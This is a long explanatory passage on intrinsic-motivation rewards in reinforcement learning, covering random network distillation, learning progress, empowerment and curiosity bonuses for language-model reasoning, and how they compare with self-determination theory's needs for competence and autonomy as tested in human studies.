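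Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, made a more radical change. Their agent doesn't predict the future at all. A target network with random weights that never change turns each image $x$ into a list of numbers $f(x)$. A second network, the predictor $\hat f$, trains on the images the agent sees and tries to reproduce the target's output. The bonus is

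$$r = \lVert \hat f(x) - f(x) \rVert^2.$$

The numbers $f(x)$ are arbitrary, but they are always the same for the same image, so the predictor can learn them. It predicts them well for images similar to those it has trained on and badly for unfamiliar ones. In a small test with handwritten digits, the team trained a predictor on many zeros and a varying number of examples of another digit. The more examples of the other digit it trained on, the lower its error on new images of that digit.

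Burda and colleagues list four causes of prediction error. The model may have seen too few similar examples, the outcome may be random, the model may be too simple or lack necessary information, or training may have failed to find the best version of the model. Only a lack of examples is a sign of novelty. A fixed target removes the randomness, and a designer can give the predictor enough capacity to copy the target. The screen could still cause trouble because it keeps supplying new images, and the predictor's error on them would fall only as fast as it learned to generalise from one random pattern to another.

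### Fifty-four environments and a television

Most early work added a curiosity reward to a game's own score. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) removed the score to test prediction error as the only reward. The study used 54 environments: 48 Atari games, *Super Mario Bros.*, two-player *Pong*, a juggling simulation, a simulated four-legged "ant" and two mazes.

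They also hid the signal that a game has ended, because it can reveal the task. In *Breakout*, where the player keeps a ball in play to knock out bricks, an agent that earns 1 for every step it stays alive will get a high score. Without the signal, dying is like any other transition, except that it takes the agent back to the start. The agents still learned to avoid dying, because they had seen the start so often that it was easy to predict.

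Agents using Pathak and colleagues' learned features scored higher than random play in 75% of the Atari games, and agents using features from a fixed random network did so in 70%. The learned features outperformed the random ones in 55% of the games. Random play is a low standard, but these agents were never rewarded for scoring points. In *Super Mario Bros.*, an agent trained on 2,048 parallel copies of the game discovered 11 levels. When curious agents controlled both sides in *Pong*, their rallies grew so long that the emulator broke down.

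The high scores partly reflect how people design games. Games usually reward players for doing well by showing them something new, so an agent that looks for new things will often do well by accident. In *Breakout*, every brick the ball knocks out leaves a more complicated pattern, which is harder to predict. When surprise and a higher score require different actions, the agent pursues surprise. In ordinary *Pong*, it maximized the number of bounces and its score levelled off. It did worse than random play in some games. Burda and colleagues cite *Atlantis* and *Ice Hockey* as games where the score had little to do with exploration or the agent explored badly.

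They then tested the noisy television in a nine-room maze with a reward of 1 at the far end. Without the television, agents that lacked curiosity never found the goal, while agents with curiosity typically learned to reach it every time. When the team added a television and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random, learning slowed drastically, though some agents eventually reached the goal consistently. The learned features did not prevent this slowdown. The agent's own action changed the picture, so features that reveal its actions would also register the television.

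The random network distillation paper has the clearest figures for the damage, measured in an ordinary game, *Montezuma's Revenge*. Burda and colleagues compared their bonus with a standard prediction-error bonus, using agents that differed only in what the network had to predict. The table gives the average final scores.

| Player | Score |
|---|---|
| Random network distillation | 8,152 |
| Average human | 4,753 |
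| No bonus | 2,497 |
| Error in predicting the next observation | 400 |

Rewarding the agent for ordinary prediction errors worked worse than giving it no bonus. The game sometimes repeated the agent's previous action at random, to stop agents from memorising a fixed sequence of moves. As a result, an agent near a doorway couldn't predict whether one more step would take it through. The agent with the prediction-error bonus went back and forth between two rooms, because the unpredictable crossings kept earning it the bonus.

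Random network distillation also had limits. It scored well above the agent without a bonus in *Venture* and *Private Eye*, but about the same in *Solaris*, and neither agent found any positive reward in *Pitfall!*. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, once the agent had collected the rewards it knew how to get, it often kept jumping back and forth over a moving skull, perhaps because such dangerous moments remained rare in its experience. It also rarely finished the game's first level, which has four keys and six doors. Each key works once, and the last room is behind two doors, so the player has to save keys by leaving easier doors shut. The bonus for doing so was too small to make up for the points lost by not opening them.

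A comparison a year later suggests that some of the progress on this game had little to do with better bonuses. *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019) combined several bonuses with the same strong learning algorithm, Rainbow. The 2016 pseudo-counts matched the more recent bonuses and reached 5,000 points within 200 million frames. Every method did better than originally reported, mostly because the original experiments had used weaker algorithms. The test was not entirely fair to random network distillation, as it left out other techniques that had been critical to that method's results.

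### Rewarding improvement

Schmidhuber's own answer to the random screen was to reward the agent for becoming less wrong. If $e_n$ is the agent's error about some event and $e_{n+1}$ is its error after one more observation, its learning progress is

$$r = e_n - e_{n+1}.$$

The screen now gives a reward of $0.25 - 0.25 = 0$. The bare room also gives no reward, since the agent has no errors left to reduce. The lever gives a reward only while the agent is getting better at predicting the lamps. These rewards add up to 0.25 per lamp, the full drop in prediction error from ignorance to certainty.

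A single error is a poor measure of how well an agent predicts, because a guess can be right by luck. Schmidhuber therefore added a second module that learns how reliable the world model's predictions are in each situation. The agent trains both modules after every step, and its reward is the change in estimated reliability. He tested this with Q-learning in a simulated world of 100 states, where some reactions were random and others predictable. The world model's errors on the predictable reactions fell up to ten times faster than with random exploration, because the agent soon stopped exploring where it could not improve.

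Oudeyer and colleagues wanted to apply the same idea to a robot that can do several different things, but found a flaw in the obvious way of measuring progress, which is to compare the robot's latest errors with those just before. Suppose its average error is 0.6 when it tries to grip objects and 0.1 when it follows a light with its head. Switching from gripping to following the light then looks like progress of 0.5, although the robot has learned nothing. It could earn more reward by switching between activities than by practising either of them.

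Their system, Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity, compares like with like. The robot stores its experiences and sorts them into regions, starting with one. When a region holds more than a set number of experiences, the system splits it in two, choosing the cut that makes the outcomes within each part as similar as possible. Each region has its own predictor and its own list of past errors. Progress in a region is the difference between two averages, typically of about 25 errors each, taken 15 steps apart:

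$$r_t = \bar e_{t-15} - \bar e_t$$

Here $t$ counts only the experiences in that region. The robot then chooses the action it expects to bring the most progress at the next step. Oudeyer and colleagues left out later rewards to keep the results easy to interpret.

In one experiment, a robot was placed on a baby's play mat with objects it could learn to manipulate. It first spent its time on situations that were easy to learn, then on harder ones, and avoided those where it could learn nothing. Nobody had programmed this order. It resembles the shift toward greater complexity that Berlyne and Dember found in infants and rats, but the robot's shift came from a reward for reducing its prediction errors, not from a built-in preference for complexity.

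A robot can also measure progress by how often it reaches its goals. If it has gone from reaching a cup in 20% of attempts to reaching it in 50%, its progress on that goal is 0.3. A goal it always reaches and a goal it never reaches both score zero. Baldassarre describes a 2016 system by Vieri Santucci and colleagues that chose which skill to practise by how much its competence at each was improving. *Intrinsic Motivation in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Latyshev and Panov, 2023) calls such signals competence-based and contrasts them with knowledge-based signals, which depend only on what the agent observes and does.

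The main practical problem with rewarding learning progress has been the amount of computation it requires. The agent has to compare how good its predictions are now with how good they were before, in every kind of situation. Pathak and colleagues wrote in 2017 that nobody had a computationally feasible way to do this, and Burda and colleagues gave the same reason for preferring random network distillation. Also, if a skill takes a long time to show any improvement, its error curve is flat at first, and the agent can't distinguish it from noise.

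Learning progress is closely related to counting mathematically. Bellemare and colleagues define the prediction gain of a density model as $\log \rho' - \log \rho$, the increase in the log-probability the model assigns to an image after seeing it once more. For the image whose probability rose from 0.10 to 0.1009, the gain is about 0.009, while its pseudo-count of 100 gives a bonus of 0.1. Both shrink as the image becomes familiar, but the gain shrinks much faster. Bellemare and colleagues prove that the gain never exceeds $1/\hat N$. By Kolter and Ng's result, an agent rewarded only for its immediate gain therefore explores too little to be sure of finding near-optimal behaviour.

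### Rewarding control

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv's *Empowerment* (2005) proposed a measure that doesn't depend on what the agent has learned. They noticed that useful things tend to give their owner more options. Sugar lets a bacterium survive long enough to move elsewhere, and money lets a person do more things. Players of the board game Othello improved when they learned to value mobility, the number of moves open to them. Since several actions can have the same effect, their measure is based on how many effects the agent can produce and tell apart, rather than how many actions it can take.

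They treat the agent's actions as messages that it sends through the world to its own sensors. Empowerment is the capacity of this channel, the greatest amount of information about the actions $A$ that can show up in the later observation $S'$:

$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \max_{p(a)} I(A; S'), \qquad I(A; S') = H(S') - H(S' \mid A)$$

$H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits, and $I$ is mutual information. $H(S')$ is the uncertainty about what the agent will sense next, and $H(S' \mid A)$ is the uncertainty that remains once we know which action it took. The maximum is over all the ways the agent could assign probabilities to its actions. To look further ahead, we can replace the single action with a sequence of $n$ actions and the next observation with the one $n$ steps later.

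If the agent uses the four lever positions equally often, the four lamp patterns are equally likely, so $H(S')$ is 2 bits. The position fully determines the pattern, so no uncertainty remains to subtract and the empowerment is 2 bits. At the screen, $H(S')$ is 64 bits, one for each pixel, but all 64 remain uncertain whatever the agent does, so the empowerment is zero. In the bare room nothing changes, so the empowerment is also zero, as long as the agent can't reach a door in one step. A lever that worked half the time and otherwise set the lamps at random would give about 0.45 bits of empowerment.

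Klyubin and colleagues first used empowerment to design agents, not to reward them. In their experiments, a simulated agent moved on a grid around a signal source, and they used an evolutionary search to look for the arrangement of sensors that gave the agent the most empowerment over four steps.

Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, shows how to turn the measure into a reward. Like Pathak and colleagues, he trains an inverse model, $q$, to infer the action from the states before and after it. The reward compares the inverse model's answer with the policy $\pi$, the probability with which the agent chooses each action:

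$$r_t = \log q(a_t \mid s_t, s_{t+1}) - \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)$$

Suppose the agent picks each lever position a quarter of the time. The lamps show which one it picked, so $q$ is 1 and, with logarithms to base 2, the reward is $0 + 2 = 2$ bits. In front of the screen, the result gives no information about the action, so the best estimate for $q$ is a quarter and the reward is $-2 + 2 = 0$. If the agent always pulled the lever to the same position, $\pi$ would be 1 and the reward would also be zero, so the agent has to keep varying its actions to earn anything. The average reward is never more than the true empowerment, and equals it only if the inverse model is accurate and the agent mixes its actions in the best proportions. Earlier methods such as VIC and DIAYN also based rewards on mutual information, but for whole skills instead of single actions.

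One weakness of empowerment as a reward is that it does not fade with repetition. The lever is worth 2 bits on the first pull and 2 bits on the millionth, so an agent that has found it has no reason to leave. Belikov notes that such an agent could stay in a small area with many states to switch between. Empowerment also counts control that has no further use. In an example from Klyubin and colleagues, an animal that lives in total darkness but can produce a flash of light would keep both its eyes and its flash, even if the flash served no other purpose. Looking far ahead also takes a lot of computation, since an agent with four actions has more than a million possible sequences of ten.

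The next table gives the rewards after the agent has spent 100 steps in each room, long enough to learn everything it can about the lever. It assumes that $\beta = 1$, that the table of counts treats each image or lamp pattern as a separate state, and that the agent uses each lever position equally often. Errors are per pixel or lamp.

| Reward | Bare room | Random screen | Lever |
|---|---|---|---|
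| Count bonus | 0.1 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Prediction error | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Learning progress | 0 | 0 | 0 (positive while learning) |
| Empowerment | 0 bits | 0 bits | 2 bits |

Baldassarre's distinction divides these families by whether the reward depends on what some part of the agent has learned. Prediction error and learning progress do, so they tend to disappear for good once that part has learned, unless it forgets. Hunger, by contrast, returns after it is satisfied. Count-based rewards also shrink, but they do so because visits accumulate, whether or not the agent has learned anything. Empowerment doesn't follow this pattern, because it depends on the agent's situation and not on its knowledge.

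### Which bonuses researchers use now

Researchers are still working on the older bonuses for games and robots. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) calls robust exploration around noisy televisions an open problem, more than thirty years after Schmidhuber described it. Its proposed reward, Learning Progress Monitoring, is a new version of his remedy. It was partly inspired by a 2021 study in which Alexandr Ten and colleagues found that people track their own learning progress as they explore. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) modifies random network distillation by drawing the target's output from a normal distribution, to make the bonus more consistent.

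Empowerment is further from routine use. Belikov's September 2026 article is a research agenda. One experiment he proposes would limit agents' energy so that they could not stay forever in one comfortable spot, such as the lever room. He also suggests combining several intrinsic rewards so that each makes up for the others' failures.

Much of the newer work is on training language models to reason. A model writes out a long solution and typically receives a reward only if the final answer is correct, so rewards are sparse, as in *Montezuma's Revenge*. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) lists intrinsic rewards as one of five ways to improve exploration in this setting, along with tree search, curriculum learning and others. A curriculum concentrates training on problems that the model can learn from at its current level. This has much the same purpose as choosing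 goals by learning progress, although a designer can also set the order of problems without measuring progress.

The older formulas don't transfer easily. According to *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025), plain counting is unsuited to such a large space of possible answers, while curiosity modules and random network distillation need extra networks that make large-scale training much more complicated. It uses the language model's own internal representations instead, with what statisticians call an elliptical bonus. If $\phi$ is the list of numbers that represents an answer, the usual form is

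$$r = \sqrt{\phi^{\top} \Sigma^{-1} \phi},$$

where the matrix $\Sigma$ sums up the representations of earlier answers. The bonus is large when an answer points in a direction that earlier ones rarely took. If every answer had its own separate entry in $\phi$, this would reduce to roughly $1/\sqrt{N}$, the bonus from the bare room. Others have kept closer to the original idea, and *Count Counts* (2025) applies count-based rewards to language-model reasoning.

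*CDE* (2025) uses the word "curiosity" for something else. Its bonus $B$ is the average of $-\log p$ over the words of an answer, where $p$ is the probability that the model itself gave to each word. The bonus is high when the model has written something it considered unlikely. The total reward is

$$\tilde r = r + \min\!\left(\frac{|r|}{\kappa},\ \alpha B\right),$$

where $r$ is the ordinary reward for the answer, $\alpha$ scales the bonus and $\kappa$ limits it. With $\kappa = 4$, for instance, a correct answer worth 1 could earn at most 0.25 extra for being unusual. The cap keeps the model from writing strange text for its own sake. It also means that if a wrong answer is worth 0, its bonus is 0 too. Such a bonus can favour less obvious correct solutions, but it can't guide a model that has yet to find any, which was the whole point of a bonus in *Montezuma's Revenge*. Nor does the model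 predict anything about an outside world, as Schmidhuber's and Pathak's agents did.

*Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) reports gains from a related method. When a model is trained only for accuracy, it tends to explore less over time, and its performance levels off or even declines. At steps where the model was uncertain which word to write next, the method adds a bonus, again capped, to the estimate of how much better an answer did than expected. This encouraged longer and deeper chains of reasoning. Performance improved substantially even when the model could make many attempts at each problem, which suggests that it could now solve some problems it could not solve before.

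## Do the formulas capture the psychological needs?

Learning progress and empowerment are the intrinsic rewards that look most like psychological concepts. Learning progress rewards an agent for improving, and empowerment rewards it for being able to affect its surroundings. Both sound like Deci and Ryan's need for competence. The needs for autonomy and relatedness have no such obvious counterparts.

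Even for competence, an engineer first has to know what the word means. In *Advancing Self-Determination Theory via computational modelling*, Deterding, Guckelsberger and colleagues (2026) found three meanings in the theory's main books from 1985, 2002 and 2017. Effectance is noticing that one's action has caused something, intended or not. Task performance is doing well at something one set out to do. Capacity growth is noticing that one has improved a skill or gained a new one.

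They use video games to show how these can occur separately. A player can enjoy setting off a spectacular explosion while playing badly. She can feel competent on a level she mastered long ago, even though she is no longer learning. Players of very hard games report feeling themselves improve while they repeatedly fail.

Each meaning can also be read in more than one way. White, from whom Deci and Ryan took effectance, thought that interest in causing effects fades once a situation has no new possibilities, but later texts don't always require novelty. Good performance might mean doing anything well, or only doing well at something that takes skill. Capacities can grow in strength, as when a cook gets better at chopping vegetables, or in range, as when he also learns to blanch them.

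Deterding and colleagues don't consider a broad concept a fault in itself. The three meanings may usually occur together in practice, and an analysis of wording can't show otherwise. But a formula has to represent one of them or combine them in a specified way.

### A formula for each meaning

The same four researchers looked for suitable formulas in a companion article, *Towards a Formal Theory of the Need for Competence* (Lintunen, Ady and colleagues, 2025). They worked from a 2024 version of the list, which had a fourth meaning, skill use. This covers noticing an opportunity to use a skill and noticing that one is using it.

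For effectance they chose a reward called RIDE, short for Rewarding Impact-Driven Exploration:

$$r_t = \frac{\lVert \phi(s_{t+1}) - \phi(s_t) \rVert}{\sqrt{N(s_{t+1})}}$$

The numerator measures how much the situation changed in one step, using learned features $\phi$ like those Pathak and colleagues used, which favour things the agent can control. The denominator shrinks the reward as the agent reaches the resulting state more often, and this count supplies the novelty that White had in mind. In the lever room, if the features are just the two lamps, going from both off to both on is a change of $\sqrt{2}$. The agent gets about 1.41 the first time it reaches the lit state and 0.14 the hundredth time. Unlike a prediction-error bonus, RIDE rewards an effect even if the agent predicted it perfectly.

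RIDE's reward matches effectance well but not exactly, because effectance requires the agent to know that it caused the change. RIDE's features only pick out the kinds of things the agent can affect. If somebody else pulled the lever, the lamps would change in the same way and the agent would still get the reward.

For skill use, Lintunen and colleagues turned to two systems that learn many skills at once. Each skill is a policy that the agent learns for one goal, and a goal can be as simple as a number that tells the agent which skill to practise. In Variational Intrinsic Control, or VIC, the reward for using the skill for goal $g$ is

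$$r = \log q(g \mid s_0, s_t) - \log p(g \mid s_0).$$

This is the empowerment reward with whole skills in place of single actions. The agent started in state $s_0$ and ended in $s_t$, $p$ is how often it chooses this goal from $s_0$, and $q$ is the probability that a second network assigns to the goal after seeing both states. If the agent uses four skills equally often and each ends in a different corner of a room, the reward for each is 2 bits, as with the four lever positions. If two of the skills ended in the same corner, $q$ would be a half and the reward would be 1 bit for each of them.

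A VIC agent learns which skills give it the most control from a particular starting point, which is why Lintunen and colleagues use it to model an opportunity. To model noticing that a skill is in use, they chose DIAYN, short for Diversity Is All You Need. It picks skills at random with equal probability and rewards the agent at each step by

$$r_t = \log q(g \mid s_{t+1}),$$

leaving out a constant. The reward is highest when the current state alone reveals which skill the agent is using. Simulated agents with this reward taught themselves to run, walk, hop and flip. However, a skill only has to be recognisable, so several distinctive ways of falling over would earn as much as running and hopping. People would hardly call that competence.

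Task performance has the simplest formula. In a system called RIG, Reinforcement Learning with Imagined Goals, the agent generates a goal state and gets more reward the closer it comes to it:

$$r_t = -\lVert \phi(s_{t+1}) - \phi(g) \rVert$$

The full version also gives some features more weight than others. The highest possible reward is zero, which the agent gets when it reaches its goal. The formula doesn't favour difficult goals, so an agent that picked goals to maximize this reward could choose its current state as the goal. RIG avoids this by drawing goals from a learned distribution, regardless of how easy they are to reach.

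Growth in the strength of a skill corresponds to learning progress. Lintunen and colleagues discuss a 2019 system called CURIOUS, in which a robot arm learns to move cubes. The system sorts possible goals into $N$ groups and records the arm's recent successes and failures in each. It chooses group $i$ with probability

$$p_i = \frac{\varepsilon}{N} + (1-\varepsilon)\,\frac{|LP_i|}{\sum_j |LP_j|},$$

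where $LP_i$ is the change in the success rate and $\varepsilon$ sets how often the choice is purely random. Suppose there are three groups and $\varepsilon$ is 0.1. If success has risen by 0.3 in one group, stayed the same in another and fallen by 0.1 in the last, the probabilities are about 71%, 3% and 26%.

The arm returns to the last group because the formula ignores the minus sign, so it practises skills it is forgetting. Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi (2024), in *Why learning progress needs absolute values*, argue that models of human curiosity should ignore the sign too, and that versions that keep it may explore less well. This makes sense as a rule for choosing what to practise, but it would be a strange account of satisfaction, since a pianist whose playing got worse would feel as competent as one who improved by the same amount. A psychologist using learning progress therefore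 has to decide what the measure represents. *The Curious U*, a review of theories of information-seeking, also finds that learning progress has no standard formula, and that several different mechanisms would count as learning progress.

Growth in the range of skills is harder to match with a formula. The 2004 system by Barto, Singh and Chentanez added a new skill whenever the agent met an event that its designers had marked as important, such as a light turning on. The agent therefore gained skills, but it was rewarded for surprise at reaching such events, not for having more skills.

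Learning progress fits three of the listed aspects of competence: spotting a good opportunity to use a skill, performing at a level that takes skill, and getting better. Lintunen and colleagues see this as a reason to treat competence as one need. But they see no clear connection between effectance, plain task performance and adding new skills. An agent built for one of these would not necessarily show the others.

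The formulas answer one of Sheldon and Ryan's objections to Murayama and Jach, that a purely computational account leaves out what makes information rewarding. In a learning-progress agent, information is rewarding because it helps the agent improve. A designer chose that rule, however, so the formula only shows what would follow if people found improvement rewarding. Researchers still have to test whether they do.

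### When is a challenge the right size?

The choice between performance and growth has consequences for one of self-determination theory's best-known claims, that people seek optimal challenges, which are neither too easy nor too hard. Deterding and colleagues compare two simple equations. If competence is performance, a person's satisfaction $C$ on attempt $t$ equals their success $s$ on that attempt, from 0 to 1:

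$$C(t) = s(t)$$

If competence is growth, satisfaction equals the improvement since the previous attempt:

$$C(t) = s(t) - s(t-1)$$

Suppose a woman can play an easy piece on the piano or try a hard one, and makes three attempts at each.

| Piece | Success on three attempts | Total satisfaction as performance | Total satisfaction as growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 | 2.85 | 0 |
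| Hard | 0.10, 0.30, 0.45 | 0.85 | 0.35 |

A musician should play an easy piece if she wants performance and a hard one if she wants growth. If competence is performance, the easiest available task is always the best. This contradicts both the claim that people seek challenges and Ryan and Deci's statement in their 2017 book that the pleasure of repeating an overlearned skill is not an intrinsic satisfaction.

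Deci and Ryan give different accounts of how hard an optimal challenge is. In 1985 they wrote that intrinsically motivated people prefer tasks with a less than even chance of success. In their 2017 book, they wrote that people should succeed at the vast majority of what they try and face very hard challenges only now and then. The earlier view fits growth better. The later view seems to come from the idea that people need regular positive feedback, which is closer to performance.

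Growth also explains why people change activities. Deterding and colleagues use a learning curve on which success rises quickly at first and then levels off. If success starts at 0.5 and approaches 1 along this curve, the first repetition adds about 0.05 and the fifteenth about 0.01. By then, someone who wants growth would gain more from starting an equally hard task they haven't practised.

Taken literally, their model implies that people should always choose the hardest task they can learn. This depends on their assumption that people learn every task at the same rate. With the rate they use, a task that starts at 0.1 improves by about 0.09 on the first repetition, compared with 0.05 for the moderate task. If people learned the harder task at half that rate, its first gain would be about 0.045, and the moderate task would be the better choice. So the familiar preference for medium difficulty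 could follow from growth alone if very hard tasks are slow to learn.

### What the questionnaires measure

In recent experiments, people report feeling more competent as tasks get easier. Yet in their free time, people often choose very hard games and keep playing after repeated failure. Deterding and colleagues suggest that these findings seem to conflict because psychologists have been measuring different things. Early studies of challenge recorded which tasks people chose and how long they stayed with them, which better reflects growth. Studies of feedback asked people how competent they felt, mostly with questions about performance.

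The competence scale in the Intrinsic Motivation Inventory, a 1982 questionnaire, has six items. At least five are about being good at the activity or doing well at it, such as "I think I am pretty good at this activity". All four competence items in a widely used 2015 questionnaire are also about doing things well or achieving goals. Among the common general questionnaires, Deterding and colleagues found only one item about growth (whether people have recently learned interesting new skills) and none about effectance.

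Someone who spends an hour failing at a hard game while steadily improving could honestly give low ratings on most of these questions. A researcher would then conclude that the game frustrated the player's need for competence, even though it satisfied that need under the growth definition. Deterding and colleagues acknowledge that the questionnaires predict many outcomes well, and that differences between the tasks in the two sets of studies might explain the conflict instead. Ryan helped write a 2024 questionnaire for video games that is intended to cover both performance and growth.

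The definitions also describe feeling competent, while the formulas describe actual success or improvement. A person could improve without noticing. Deterding and colleagues reply that if felt competence evolved to make people develop their abilities, the feeling should follow real improvement fairly closely.

### Do people follow their learning progress?

The best direct test comes from Ten, Kaushik and colleagues (2021), in *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration*. They analysed data from 382 people who played an online guessing game with four families of monsters. On each turn, a player chose a family, saw one of its members, guessed which of two foods it liked, and learned whether the guess was right. In the easiest family, one visible feature determined the food. The second also had an irrelevant feature. In the third, the food depended on two features together,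 and in the fourth it was random, so nobody could learn it.

Every player practised each family 15 times and then made 250 free choices. Ten and colleagues told 196 of the players to learn as much as they could about all four families for a test. The other 186 could choose whatever they liked. All received a dollar regardless of how well they did.

To explain the choices, the team gave each family a utility:

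$$U = w_{PC}\,PC + w_{LP}\,LP$$

$PC$ is the player's success rate over the last 15 attempts with that family, and $LP$ is how much that rate changed between the earlier and later parts of those attempts. In the model, a player is more likely to choose a family with a higher utility. The weights $w_{PC}$ and $w_{LP}$ differ from person to person, and a negative $w_{PC}$ means the player prefers families where they often fail.

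The model with both terms fitted better than a model with either term alone for 74% of the free group and 71% of the group expecting a test, which suggests that people are sensitive to both performance and growth. The free group leaned toward families they were good at. The group expecting a test leaned toward hard ones and spent 37% of their choices on the random family, much as a curious agent keeps watching a noisy television.

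Following progress helped players avoid this trap. Among people whose choices depended mainly on learning progress, 64% mastered all three learnable families, compared with 35% of those who mainly sought out low success rates. People also didn't need a test to learn, since 52 of the 186 in the free group mastered all three.

The study gives weaker support to the idea that people generally seek growth. The average weight on learning progress in the free group was only 0.08, with a standard deviation of 0.64, so individual weights varied widely and many people probably had negative ones. Including learning progress improves the model's fit partly because progress matters to different people in different ways.

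Poli, Meyer and colleagues, in *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*, found a more consistent pattern when people explored environments with noisy but learnable sequences of events. Participants were more likely to stay in an environment while they were making more progress there. When they moved, they tended to choose one where they expected to learn, and novelty also affected their choice. *Leveling up fun* is a much larger but less direct test, with almost 1.8 million player votes on levels of a puzzle game, a racing game and a platform game. In all three, players preferred levels of medium difficulty, as they would if they enjoyed learning. But they also liked levels that were about as hard as they expected, and they cared about achievement.

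### Experiments that control the difficulty

If people enjoy a well-matched opponent, adjusting the opponent should make a game more enjoyable. Deterding and Cutting (2023), in *Objective difficulty-skill balance impacts perceived balance but not behaviour*, tested this with 309 people who each played five matches of a board game similar to Go. They randomly assigned each person a computer opponent that played to win, to draw or to lose. Players found the opponent that aimed for a draw the most evenly matched, but this made no difference to how they behaved. Their positive experiences also did not consistently peak at an even match.

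*Difficulty-skill balance does not affect engagement and enjoyment* (Cutting, Deterding and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar result with 311 people. The computer opponent adjusted its moves so that the player would lose by 15 points, draw, or win by 15 points, in a game where players typically scored about 30. The players didn't notice the adjustment, and it had no significant effect on how much they enjoyed or engaged with the game.

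These results seem to count against the theory, but Deterding and Cutting concluded that it was not specific enough for a severe test. A defender could always say that the right level of challenge was somewhere between the ones they tried. There is another possible explanation, based on the growth equation. If success means the margin at the end of the game, an opponent that always aims for the same margin keeps success roughly constant even as the player improves, so $s(t) - s(t-1)$ is about zero in all three groups. Players could still have noticed that they were making cleverer moves, so this explanation needs its own test, for example with an opponent whose strength stays fixed while the player improves.

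Winning does seem to matter outside the laboratory. The University of Florida (2026) reported on an online game whose makers gave players more wins by adding unlabelled computer opponents. Players then spent about 50% more time in the game. The researchers attribute this to greater confidence, which fits the idea of competence as performance better than the idea of competence as growth. Still, comparing play before and after a change gives weaker evidence than a randomised experiment.

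Cutting and colleagues describe a large, older study of an online maths game in which people played longer the easier it was. In a follow-up, people preferred medium difficulty only if they had chosen the level themselves. If a challenge is attractive because people chose it, no formula for competence alone can predict how they will respond to it.

### Do people seek empowerment?

*Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game* (Brändle, Stocks and colleagues, 2023) studied 29,493 players of *Little Alchemy 2*. Players start with earth, fire, water and air and combine them two at a time to discover up to 720 items. The game gives them no external reward, but some played for thousands of turns.

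Brändle and colleagues measured an item's empowerment by how many different items it can help to create. Combining life with clay makes a human, which leads to 83 further items. Combining life with space makes an alien, which leads to only one, a UFO. This measure captures the idea of opening up options, but it differs from Klyubin and colleagues' formula. It counts items, while their formula measures bits of information between actions and observations.

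Players don't know in advance what each combination will make, so the team estimated what they might expect. The team trained neural networks on part of the game, using data on how words occur together in English, and then used the networks to predict the results of combinations outside the training data. A mixture of empowerment (coefficient 0.38) and a preference for items they had used less (0.22) best explained players' choices. Players were also more likely to continue after making an item with many uses. Making items in itself made them less likely to continue, perhaps because people like to stop after a success.

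Empowerment still predicted players' choices when the team compared each chosen combination with an alternative that would have had the same result, success or failure. This suggests that players weren't just trying to make combinations that worked, though the coefficient for empowerment in this test was only 0.08.

They also ran an experiment with a smaller version of the game and a second version that had the same structure but scrambled pictures and nonsense names. The 97 people who played with meaningful items made an average of 466 attempts and favoured empowering combinations. The 98 who played with meaningless items averaged 159 attempts and showed no such preference. They may still have wanted more options, but they had no way to guess which items would provide them. Unlike players of the original game, both groups also received money for finding new items.

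Even the original result could be explained by a desire for novelty alone, because in this game having more control is nearly the same as having more to discover. An item with 83 uses offers 83 discoveries, so a player who wanted only novelty and thought a few steps ahead would also choose it.

A newer study, *Intrinsically motivated humans and agents in open-world exploration* (Lidayan, Du and colleagues, 2026), uses the information formula itself. The researchers had 26 children aged 8 to 12 and 24 adults play *Crafter*, a simple game similar to *Minecraft*, for up to 20 minutes without giving them a goal. They recorded how far each player got in tasks such as collecting wood, making a pickaxe and mining coal. From each player's own actions and results, they then calculated how many bits of control the player had experienced in each state and added these up.

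Adults and children with more empowerment explored further. Adults also explored further than learning agents trained with rewards for variety or new information. The adults made about 2,700 moves on average, while the agents made a million, but the adults had a lifetime of experience to draw on. Lidayan and colleagues suggest that empowerment may be part of what the agents lacked.

But the way they measured empowerment makes the correlation hard to interpret. They added it up over all states and gave low values to actions a player had not tried, so players who explored more would tend to get a higher total, whatever their reason for exploring. Agents rewarded for new information also reached higher empowerment than the children, even though they were not rewarded for empowerment. A high total therefore does not show that a player was seeking control. A better test would be to train agents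 to seek empowerment and compare how they play, but the team found that this required too much computation.

The result from their smallest sample fits the goal-based systems better. Ten of the children talked to themselves enough for the team to analyse what they said. Those who more often stated a goal, such as getting some meat, also achieved more, with a correlation of 0.80. The sample is tiny, though, and more motivated children may simply have talked more about their goals.

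### Control without willingness

Empowerment measures control, though it can look like a formula for autonomy because both seem to be about freedom. In the grid world of *From Curiosity to Competence* (2025), for example, empowerment is low on slippery ice, where the agent can't control where it will end up.

Autonomy, in Deci and Ryan's sense, depends on whether a person acts willingly. Empowerment can't reflect this, because its formula takes the maximum over all possible ways of choosing actions. Its value is therefore the same whichever action the agent takes and whatever its reason for taking it.

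A person's control over outcomes can even increase while her willingness decreases. Suppose a worker has two buttons that do nothing, so her empowerment is zero. Her manager then pays her for each press of the left button and fines her for each press of the right. Her choice now determines whether she gains or loses money, so her empowerment rises to 1 bit, but Deci and Ryan would expect her to feel more controlled. A pianist who agrees to play a piece exactly as written gives up many options but may still play entirely willingly.

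The maths game and the experiments on offering people a choice suggest that options matter to autonomy in practice. A formula that counts options may therefore describe one of the conditions that help people feel autonomous, but it would miss a threat that left all of their options open.

Engineers also call agents autonomous when they generate their own goals, as RIG and CURIOUS do. This is closer to independence, which Deci and Ryan distinguish from autonomy. A RIG agent pursues whichever goal it draws. It can't accept one goal wholeheartedly and pursue another only because it feels it must, the way Leah wrote her essays out of guilt.

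The Q-learning update does not distinguish between sources of reward, so a point for avoiding a punishment counts the same as a point for learning something. An engineer could multiply a competence score by an autonomy score, so that improvement under pressure counted for nothing. This would roughly match the theory's claim that people need both competence and autonomy for intrinsic motivation, but there is still no method for calculating the autonomy score.

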